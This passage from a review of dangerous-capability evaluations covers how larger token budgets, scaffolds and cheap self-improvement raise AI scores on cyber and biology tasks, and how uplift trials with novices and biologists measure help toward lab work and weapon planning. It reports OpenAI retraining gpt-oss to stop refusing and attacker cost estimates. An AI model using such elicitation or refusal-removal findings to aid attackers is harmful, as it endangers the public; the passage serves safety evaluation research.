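Suppose a model scores 40 with a plain prompt and 50 with a new scaffold, and a model trained with eight times as much compute scores 50 with the plain prompt. The scaffold then has a compute-equivalent gain of 8. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques and estimated a gain above 5 for most of them and above 20 for some. They ran no new experiments, and the result depends on the benchmark, because a technique worth a factor of 20 on one set of tasks may do nothing on another. Someone who adds a scaffold gets the benefit of a more expensive model without paying to train one, so the developer's training bill is a poor guide to what an attacker can afford.

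### Success as a function of tokens

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the effect of letting models work for longer with the scaffold unchanged. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For cybersecurity, they reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

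McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple scaffold and three kinds of help. The first was a token budget of 5 to 30 million per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and up to 50 or 100 million on the cyber tasks. Second, when the record of an attempt exceeded the model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. Third, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, although the software ended the attempt if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself.

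On the main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The cyber models made five attempts per task, all with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately chose simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what extra computing can bring out.

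They report each result as a curve. For every attempt, they noted how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = attempts that first succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

HealthBench, the medical benchmark, gives partial credit, so there they used the best score in each attempt and the point at which the model reached it. With this method, one long run also gives the result for every smaller token budget. Testers don't need separate runs at one million and two million tokens, unless the model would work differently if it were told it had fewer tokens.

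To judge whether a model was still improving when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues compared its success at the cap with its success at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model had solved 60% by 25 million tokens and 62% by the cap of 50 million, its growth at the cap would be 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points. They call growth below 1 point weak and treat such a curve as having levelled off.

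All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. But a model counted as improving if the last doubling of the token budget added just 0.3 percentage points, which takes only two late successes with 71 tasks and five attempts at each. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In that experiment, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

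### Where more tokens helped

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the extended budget with the budget other testers usually allow. The gains below are averages across the six models and both feedback conditions, and the figure after each ± is the spread.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
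| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

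The two large gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also the least certain. On both, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained a great deal and others very little. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems.

The small gains have two explanations. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and scores hardly moved, so extra tokens added almost nothing with this scaffold. On the software benchmarks, the budget grew much less because testers already allow generous budgets for them. The extended budget is only about 1.4 times the usual one for TerminalBench and less than twice the usual one for SWE-Bench Pro.

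Different starting budgets explain why this result seems to contradict a figure that AISI published for a wider audience. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and press reports such as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated it. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range that testers usually allow, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the 25% gain therefore lies within budgets that some testers already use, though someone who tested at 1 million tokens would have missed it.

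AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

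A tester can also divide a token budget among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by less than 3 points, since those tasks need long attempts. A few of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. To judge how thoroughly someone elicited a model, testers therefore need to know how that person divided the tokens as well as the total number used.

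### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible causes of this difference: a newer model might solve harder tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or use fewer tokens. On most benchmarks the first two accounted for most of the improvement, and token savings were less consistent.

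This means that the safety margin METR recommends may be too small for this year's models if a tester bases it on how much last year's gained from better elicitation. AISI's estimates of time horizons show how large the difference can be. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. On its cyber tasks, AISI estimates that one recent model has an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models at the time, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

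The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task in the suite, which takes a person 12 hours. AISI also found that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can add very little to their scores on those tasks. Testers need harder tasks to learn how much more those models can do.

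AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. So a developer who shows that a new model scores below an older one on average has not shown that it is weaker at every dangerous task.

### Rich attackers, poor attackers and the cost of testing

McFadyen and colleagues would use the high end of the curve to judge what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end to judge what is within reach of people with less. Someone interested in the model's capability can check whether the curve is still rising at the right-hand end, while someone interested in a particular attacker can use the same curve by finding that attacker's budget on the horizontal axis.

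On the cyber tasks, though, the difference in cost between the two ends of the curve is small. AISI reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most criminals could afford. The high end of the curve therefore also describes poor attackers with a single target, as long as they can set up a scaffold that keeps a model working for that many tokens. Wealth matters more to attackers who want to hit a thousand targets, which would cost about $10,000, or who need the last few points of success. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

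Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This suits the realistic-uplift reading better than a success rate does. If attempts cost $10 and one in five works, a success costs $50. On hard tasks, this figure first fell as the budget grew, because attempts on a very small budget almost never finish. It then rose as models spent tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, well below the largest budget tested, but a state that badly wants to get into one network might keep going.

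Defenders may gain less than attackers from spending more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests AI agents on 40 hacking challenges and on investigations of recorded attacks, and compares the results by cost. Success at hacking rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive performance within about 20 tool calls. The investigations may have been shorter or easier than the challenges, so this is weak evidence about attack and defence in general.

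Attackers can afford long attempts, but costs add up for testers, who need many tasks and several attempts at each. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. At just under $60 per attempt, they would cost about $21,000. A government institute can afford that, but some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. Developers also release models quickly, which leaves less time for long runs.

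AISI's answer is a program that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. Those tests used public benchmarks such as sets of mathematics problems, and AISI warns that the savings may be smaller where testers had planned only a few long attempts. Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because the testers may be looking for a single success in several hundred attempts. The program therefore collects more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This precaution matters most to someone who reads the score as a lower bound, and it means that the rarest successes take the most attempts to study.

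### Would an attacker know which answer was right?

Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points on average. An attacker's gain would depend partly on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and 9.3 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success for the other three benchmarks.

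They consider this kind of feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as running code or a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. It is realistic for much of cybersecurity, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit gave access. Someone who asks a model why a laboratory experiment failed would have to repeat the experiment to check the answer, which might take days and use up materials, and they could misinterpret the result. The curve with feedback is therefore a reasonable guide to some cyberattacks but probably too high for advice on laboratory work.

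Even in cybersecurity, an attacker who knows that an attempt failed may not be able to try again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can work on it for as long as they like, but someone guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account after a few tries and alert its owner. The relevant score for the file is the chance of at least one success in many attempts, while for the website it is closer to the success rate of a single attempt, made after as much practice elsewhere as the attacker can arrange.

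AISI gave feedback in all its cyber runs, so its results can't show how much of the continued growth at 50 million tokens depended on the feedback.

### An attacker with $36

AISI varied the budget but did not say who would pay it. Wei and colleagues instead started with the attacker's resources. They allowed eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and estimated the cost at less than $36. The attacker could use only an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and whatever the model learned from its own successes and failures. They ruled out help from a stronger model or outside experts because they wanted any gain to come from the model itself.

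The researchers tested five ways to spend a $36 computing budget: more attempts, longer attempts, instructions that the model rewrote after each failure, further training on the model's own successful attempts, and automatic redesign of the scaffold. The main test was a set of 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. With the basic scaffold and a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of them on average. The best method raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

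Rewriting the instructions worked best, better than repeating the same attempt. A tester who reports only the success rate over ten or twelve identical attempts may therefore underestimate what an attack that takes little effort can achieve. Further training on just 33 successful attempts also helped. More rounds of training made the model's answers less varied, which made repeated attempts less useful.

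The comparison somewhat favors the attacker because it measures several tries against one. Wei and colleagues say the gains were largest for targets that an attacker can reset. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent in advance, and the methods for doing that used more compute.

The $36 limit also covers only computing, not skill. Wei and colleagues argue that their methods could help less sophisticated attackers, because the agent improves itself and needs no expert knowledge of security. But somebody has to write and run the software, and here university and industry researchers did. They have published their code, which makes this easier for the next person. The experiment gives a good estimate of what a technically competent person with very little money could get from this model on easy tasks, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with the same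 $36.

### An attacker with a million dollars

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran a similar experiment to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They excluded only attackers who could build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker and retrained the model with OpenAI's own methods.

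They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. After this step alone, the model scored above the human experts on one set of long-form biology questions, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. The zero measured the safety training, which anyone with the weights and some skill can remove.

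Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag tasks. The biology training raised many scores substantially, but the model remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, OpenAI's earlier closed model, by one point on one of the company's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two models were about equal on average on four outside tests. The retrained models scored below o3 on OpenAI's internal biology and cyber evaluations combined.

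OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its internal safety group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss also fell short of High in both biology and cybersecurity.

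The design uses a strong red team in place of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice could not have assembled the training data, so if a team with those advantages fails to reach the threshold, that is good evidence about what a novice could have extracted at the time. It is weaker evidence about a novice's uplift, because no novices took part, and the argument also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The result also doesn't cover methods invented since then.

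Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk. The retrained model was generally the most capable in biology, by a small margin. But they had not retrained the other models, as an attacker could have, so the real advantage of gpt-oss was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

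In one experiment $36 bought a gain of more than 40%, while in the other OpenAI's resources produced fairly modest gains on some tests, because the starting points were different. Wei and colleagues began with a basic scaffold and one attempt. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of the same kind that Wallace and colleagues then added, and they ran it at its highest reasoning setting from the start. Wallace and colleagues expected specific improvements and no dramatic change in general ability. They also found that taking the most popular of several answers did not improve results on two of the biology tests, and that extra scaffolding helped little in cybersecurity. A better elicitor adds most to a model that nobody has worked on seriously, so a record of what testers have already tried helps in judging how large the safety margin should be.

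### Scores that are too high

More effort can also raise a score for the wrong reasons. Besides buffer overflows, Project Zero tested Naptime on a harder group of programs, which a model had to crash by corrupting their memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had a much easier way to cause a crash, which the test's designers had not intended. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

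The shortcut had also exaggerated the benefit of the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo, given twenty attempts with Meta's simpler prompt and the same improved crash detection, scored 0.42 before the correction and 0.32 after. The apparent gain from Naptime therefore fell from 34 points to 23. Better tools also help a model find mistakes in the test, so testers who put great effort into elicitation have more reason to read the transcripts of successful attempts.

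McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether grading errors inflated scores. A second model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and if it sometimes accepted wrong answers, a model that submitted hundreds would eventually pass by luck. The researchers compared the grader's decisions with those of two stronger models on a sample of submissions. The grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so its errors made scores on this benchmark slightly too low. The researchers also warn that newer models may have seen some of FrontierMath's public problems in training.

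McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback and could not have told which one was correct. This is more generous than most real situations, where a person using the model would have to choose one submission. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. A small trial suggested that another model could pick out the right answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

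## Trials with people: what users of a given skill achieve

Uplift trials are meant to measure what an ordinary person gets from a model. None of the experiments on models measured this, because researchers chose the method and the model did the work. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill, split them at random into two groups and give both groups the same task, but only one group may use AI models. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else that affects success. A gap too large for chance to explain must then come from the models, and the difference between the two success rates is an estimate of U(a) for people like the participants.

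The estimate of uplift depends on what the control group may use. Researchers usually give this group internet search but block every AI model, including the AI summaries in search results. Such a trial compares having AI with having none, so it probably overstates what one new model adds for attackers who already have others. To measure what the new model adds for them, researchers would have to give the control group existing models.

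What a trial can show also depends on what the researchers score. Written answers are easy to mark, and a model working alone can answer the same questions for comparison. But a correct answer about a laboratory procedure doesn't show that the person could carry it out. To test that, researchers need a laboratory, trained staff and weeks of the participants' time.

### Novices answering biology questions

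Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer computing task, with or without models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

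Participants with access to AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a test of virology troubleshooting, and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about handling human pathogens.

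Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, they scored 0.534 to the control group's 0.582. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they think this left the models little to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

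The participants often didn't know when they were wrong. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. That error rate is tolerable for a student but not for someone who has to act on every answer in a long procedure.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants using models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. That figure may overstate the problem, because it includes anyone who never mentioned safeguards. The participants were also answering test questions rather than asking for help with a weapon.

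### An odds ratio of 4.16

In their summary, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group. But a rise from 5% to 17% is a factor of only 3.4. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from 5%, the calculation is:

odds without models = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

odds with models = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219

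chance of success with models = 0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) = 0.18

This agrees with "over 17%", since the 5% is rounded. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common. If novices could already answer half the questions, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise their accuracy to 81%, a factor of 1.6, whereas treating 4.16 as a ratio of success rates would give an impossible 208%.

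Two later papers repeat the misleading claim that accuracy rose by a factor of 4.16: *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which includes its own trial on thresholds. The difference in percentage points, about 12 or 13, is harder to misread. Even with models, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong.

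The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without models is 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with them, so the gain is well established for these participants. How far it applies to other novices is less clear, because the same ten people produced the results on all six question sets. Some of them also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which many novices would lack.

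### Assisted novices and models alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave questions to the models without a person involved. These are the tests for which they compare the two scores directly:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
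| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

The novices scored about half as high as the models on the molecular biology test and about 70% as high on LAB-Bench. A model's score on these tests is therefore a loose upper bound on what a novice can achieve.

A novice could close that gap with almost no skill, by pasting in the whole question and copying out the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Many apparently checked a correct answer, distrusted it and replaced it with a worse one. The 0.253 figure therefore reflects the habits of ten people in 2025, and those habits could change faster than their knowledge of biology. This supports the lower-bound reading, because poor elicitation accounted for part of the novices' apparent limit.

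But the specialists who wrote these tests had already worked out what to ask and which technical terms to use. A novice attacker whose experiment has failed has to work that out alone. Copying the model's answers therefore guarantees a novice the model's score only when someone else has written the questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices beat every model, so the model-only score did not cap what they could achieve. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models once, without examples, while the participants had up to four hours, several models and the web. The study therefore compared a weak elicitation method with a much stronger one that also included a person. McFadyen and colleagues raised models' scores on the same exam by about 12 points just by giving them a larger token budget.

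The novices' lead is also uncertain. There were only 18 questions, so the gap between 0.278 and 0.211 is little more than one question. A few participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online. Even so, the result shows why an upper limit for novices requires elicitation at least as good as theirs.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, for instance, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts, who could not use AI, had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore have come from the extra time.

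### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with physical laboratory work. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. From June to August 2025, over 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

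Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but couldn't post questions or use AI. The other group could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the safety filters turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

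The researchers announced in advance that their main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people who had models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who did not have them (6.6%).

People with models did better on other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That comparison is less secure, because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

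Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimate that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is less convincing than the measure they had announced. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

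### What nine successes can show

The laboratory trial doesn't settle whether models help novices through the whole process. On the main measure, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the control group's rate was 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of between 2% and 17%. There were only nine successes among 153 people, so models might have cut the novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

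Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes than they saw, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the control group's actual rate, the chance of a significant result was about 36% if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if models tripled them. These percentages have the same role as d, the chance that testers will bring out an ability that a model has. Someone who began with a 50% belief that models double a novice's odds of success should still put the probability at about 39% after a result that was not significant. If the belief was that models triple the odds, the probability would fall to about 21%.

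Very large effects are harder to reconcile with the result. If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as in Zhang and colleagues' trial, a success rate of 6.6% would have risen to about 23%, above the top of the interval. The laboratory trial is therefore evidence that the gain on written questions doesn't carry over in full to laboratory work.

The combined estimate is also uncertain in both directions, with an interval that includes 1 (no effect) and factors above 2.5. It also describes only a single task. If models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The counts of 4 and 5 don't show such an increase, but they are too small to rule it out.

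Part of the gap between written and practical work came from the models, which often suggested the wrong DNA fragments and reagents in one of the core tasks. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

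Weak elicitation may also explain part of the result. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed agents 50 million or more for a single attempt at a cyber task. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. But people who are stuck may also ask more questions, so this doesn't show that extra use didn't help.

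In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers likewise writes that trials in general measure the model and the user's ability to use it together. Trials may therefore underestimate what people will achieve with more practice or with better tools built on the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss by retraining it.

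Before the trial, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, which is how the realistic-uplift reading treats it.

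### A pilot with ten people

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, suggested a greater benefit from AI, but its evidence is far weaker. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it.

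If the model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues give totals of four with the model and three without, but describe only one further success in the control group, which would make its total two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done unaided.

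The pilot is more useful for its observations. In an earlier version of the setup, ChatGPT could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up on statistical significance in such trials and concentrate on how models help and where people fail. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because easier tasks leave little room to see an improvement. Hong and colleagues' trial illustrates the risk of choosing such hard tasks, because researchers learn little about uplift when nearly everyone in both groups fails. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments, which partly avoids this problem because people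 who fail one segment can still attempt the next.

### Trials of written plans

Before trials took novices into a laboratory, researchers asked people to write plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, using either a language model and the web or the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which compares earlier trials, reports no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). The result is mainly of historical interest because the trial had only 15 teams and used the models of that time.

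A year later, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its report on the models' capabilities and safety tests, states that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards.

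The 2.53 is a ratio of marks, so it is not comparable with the odds ratio of 4.16 or with the 1.4 from the laboratory. Its meaning also depends on the control group's mark. A rise from 10% to 25% of the available marks gives about the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 76%, but a plan that earned 76% would be much nearer to complete. Even a plan with three quarters of its steps right can be useless if an error in any of the other steps would make it fail.

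### Volunteers and attackers

None of the participants in these trials wanted to hurt anyone, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the results. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for doing well. Hong and colleagues did not allow participants to study the subject outside their sessions. A committed attacker might work longer, spend months learning to use the models, and try again after a failure that would make a participant lose interest.

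However, the volunteers had advantages that an attacker would lack. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and nobody had to hide their work. They also separated the tasks, so no participant had to carry a product from one stage to the next, and they simplified one of the hardest stages. The 6.6% of participants who succeeded without AI therefore had not shown that they could make a virus by themselves.

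Models also become outdated quickly. According to METR, four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how to interpret cheaper tests. That would work for models that a developer can still restrict after release, but results that arrive six months after an open-weight model is released come too late to restrict it.

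Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.277 on the virology troubleshooting test with mid-2025 models. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 0.58 for its Claude Mythos 5.1 working alone. A novice using such a model could now score much higher than 0.277, but the novice's score can't be inferred from the model's own, because the fraction of a model's performance that novices achieved varied so much from test to test.

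### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic has run trials with newer models, though mostly with trained biologists. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a trial in which people with doctorates in biology, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

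The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six biologists with only the internet. Ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Few other comparisons show what a new model adds to an existing one. The size of the gain is uncertain, because people using the even older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and a difference of one failure between groups this small may mean little.

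Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Anthropic adds that even someone with a perfect protocol would still have difficult laboratory work to do. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

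Later exercises gave everyone the model and compared people with different expertise. In June 2026, teams of general biologists using Claude Mythos 5 outscored teams that included a plant disease specialist on a defensive crop-protection task. Anthropic reports that graders judged two days of work by a two-person team equivalent to 40 to 95 working days. In September, with Mythos 5.1, specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists. The best of the three general teams beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure.

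Five teams are too few to rank the groups, and without a control group the exercise doesn't measure uplift. It is useful because it suggests that the missing specialism mattered little on this task. But every team paired its biologist with an expert in language models, so the result is a poor guide to what someone without either skill would do. MCNAIR observes in an outside review that Anthropic's judgement of the risk from Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises run with people.

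### Agents and the skill a user needs

In the protocol trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent that a person only had to start. The agent had more tools than the biologists, and nobody guided it. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the same model. All five of its protocols scored at or above the middle of the biologists' range.

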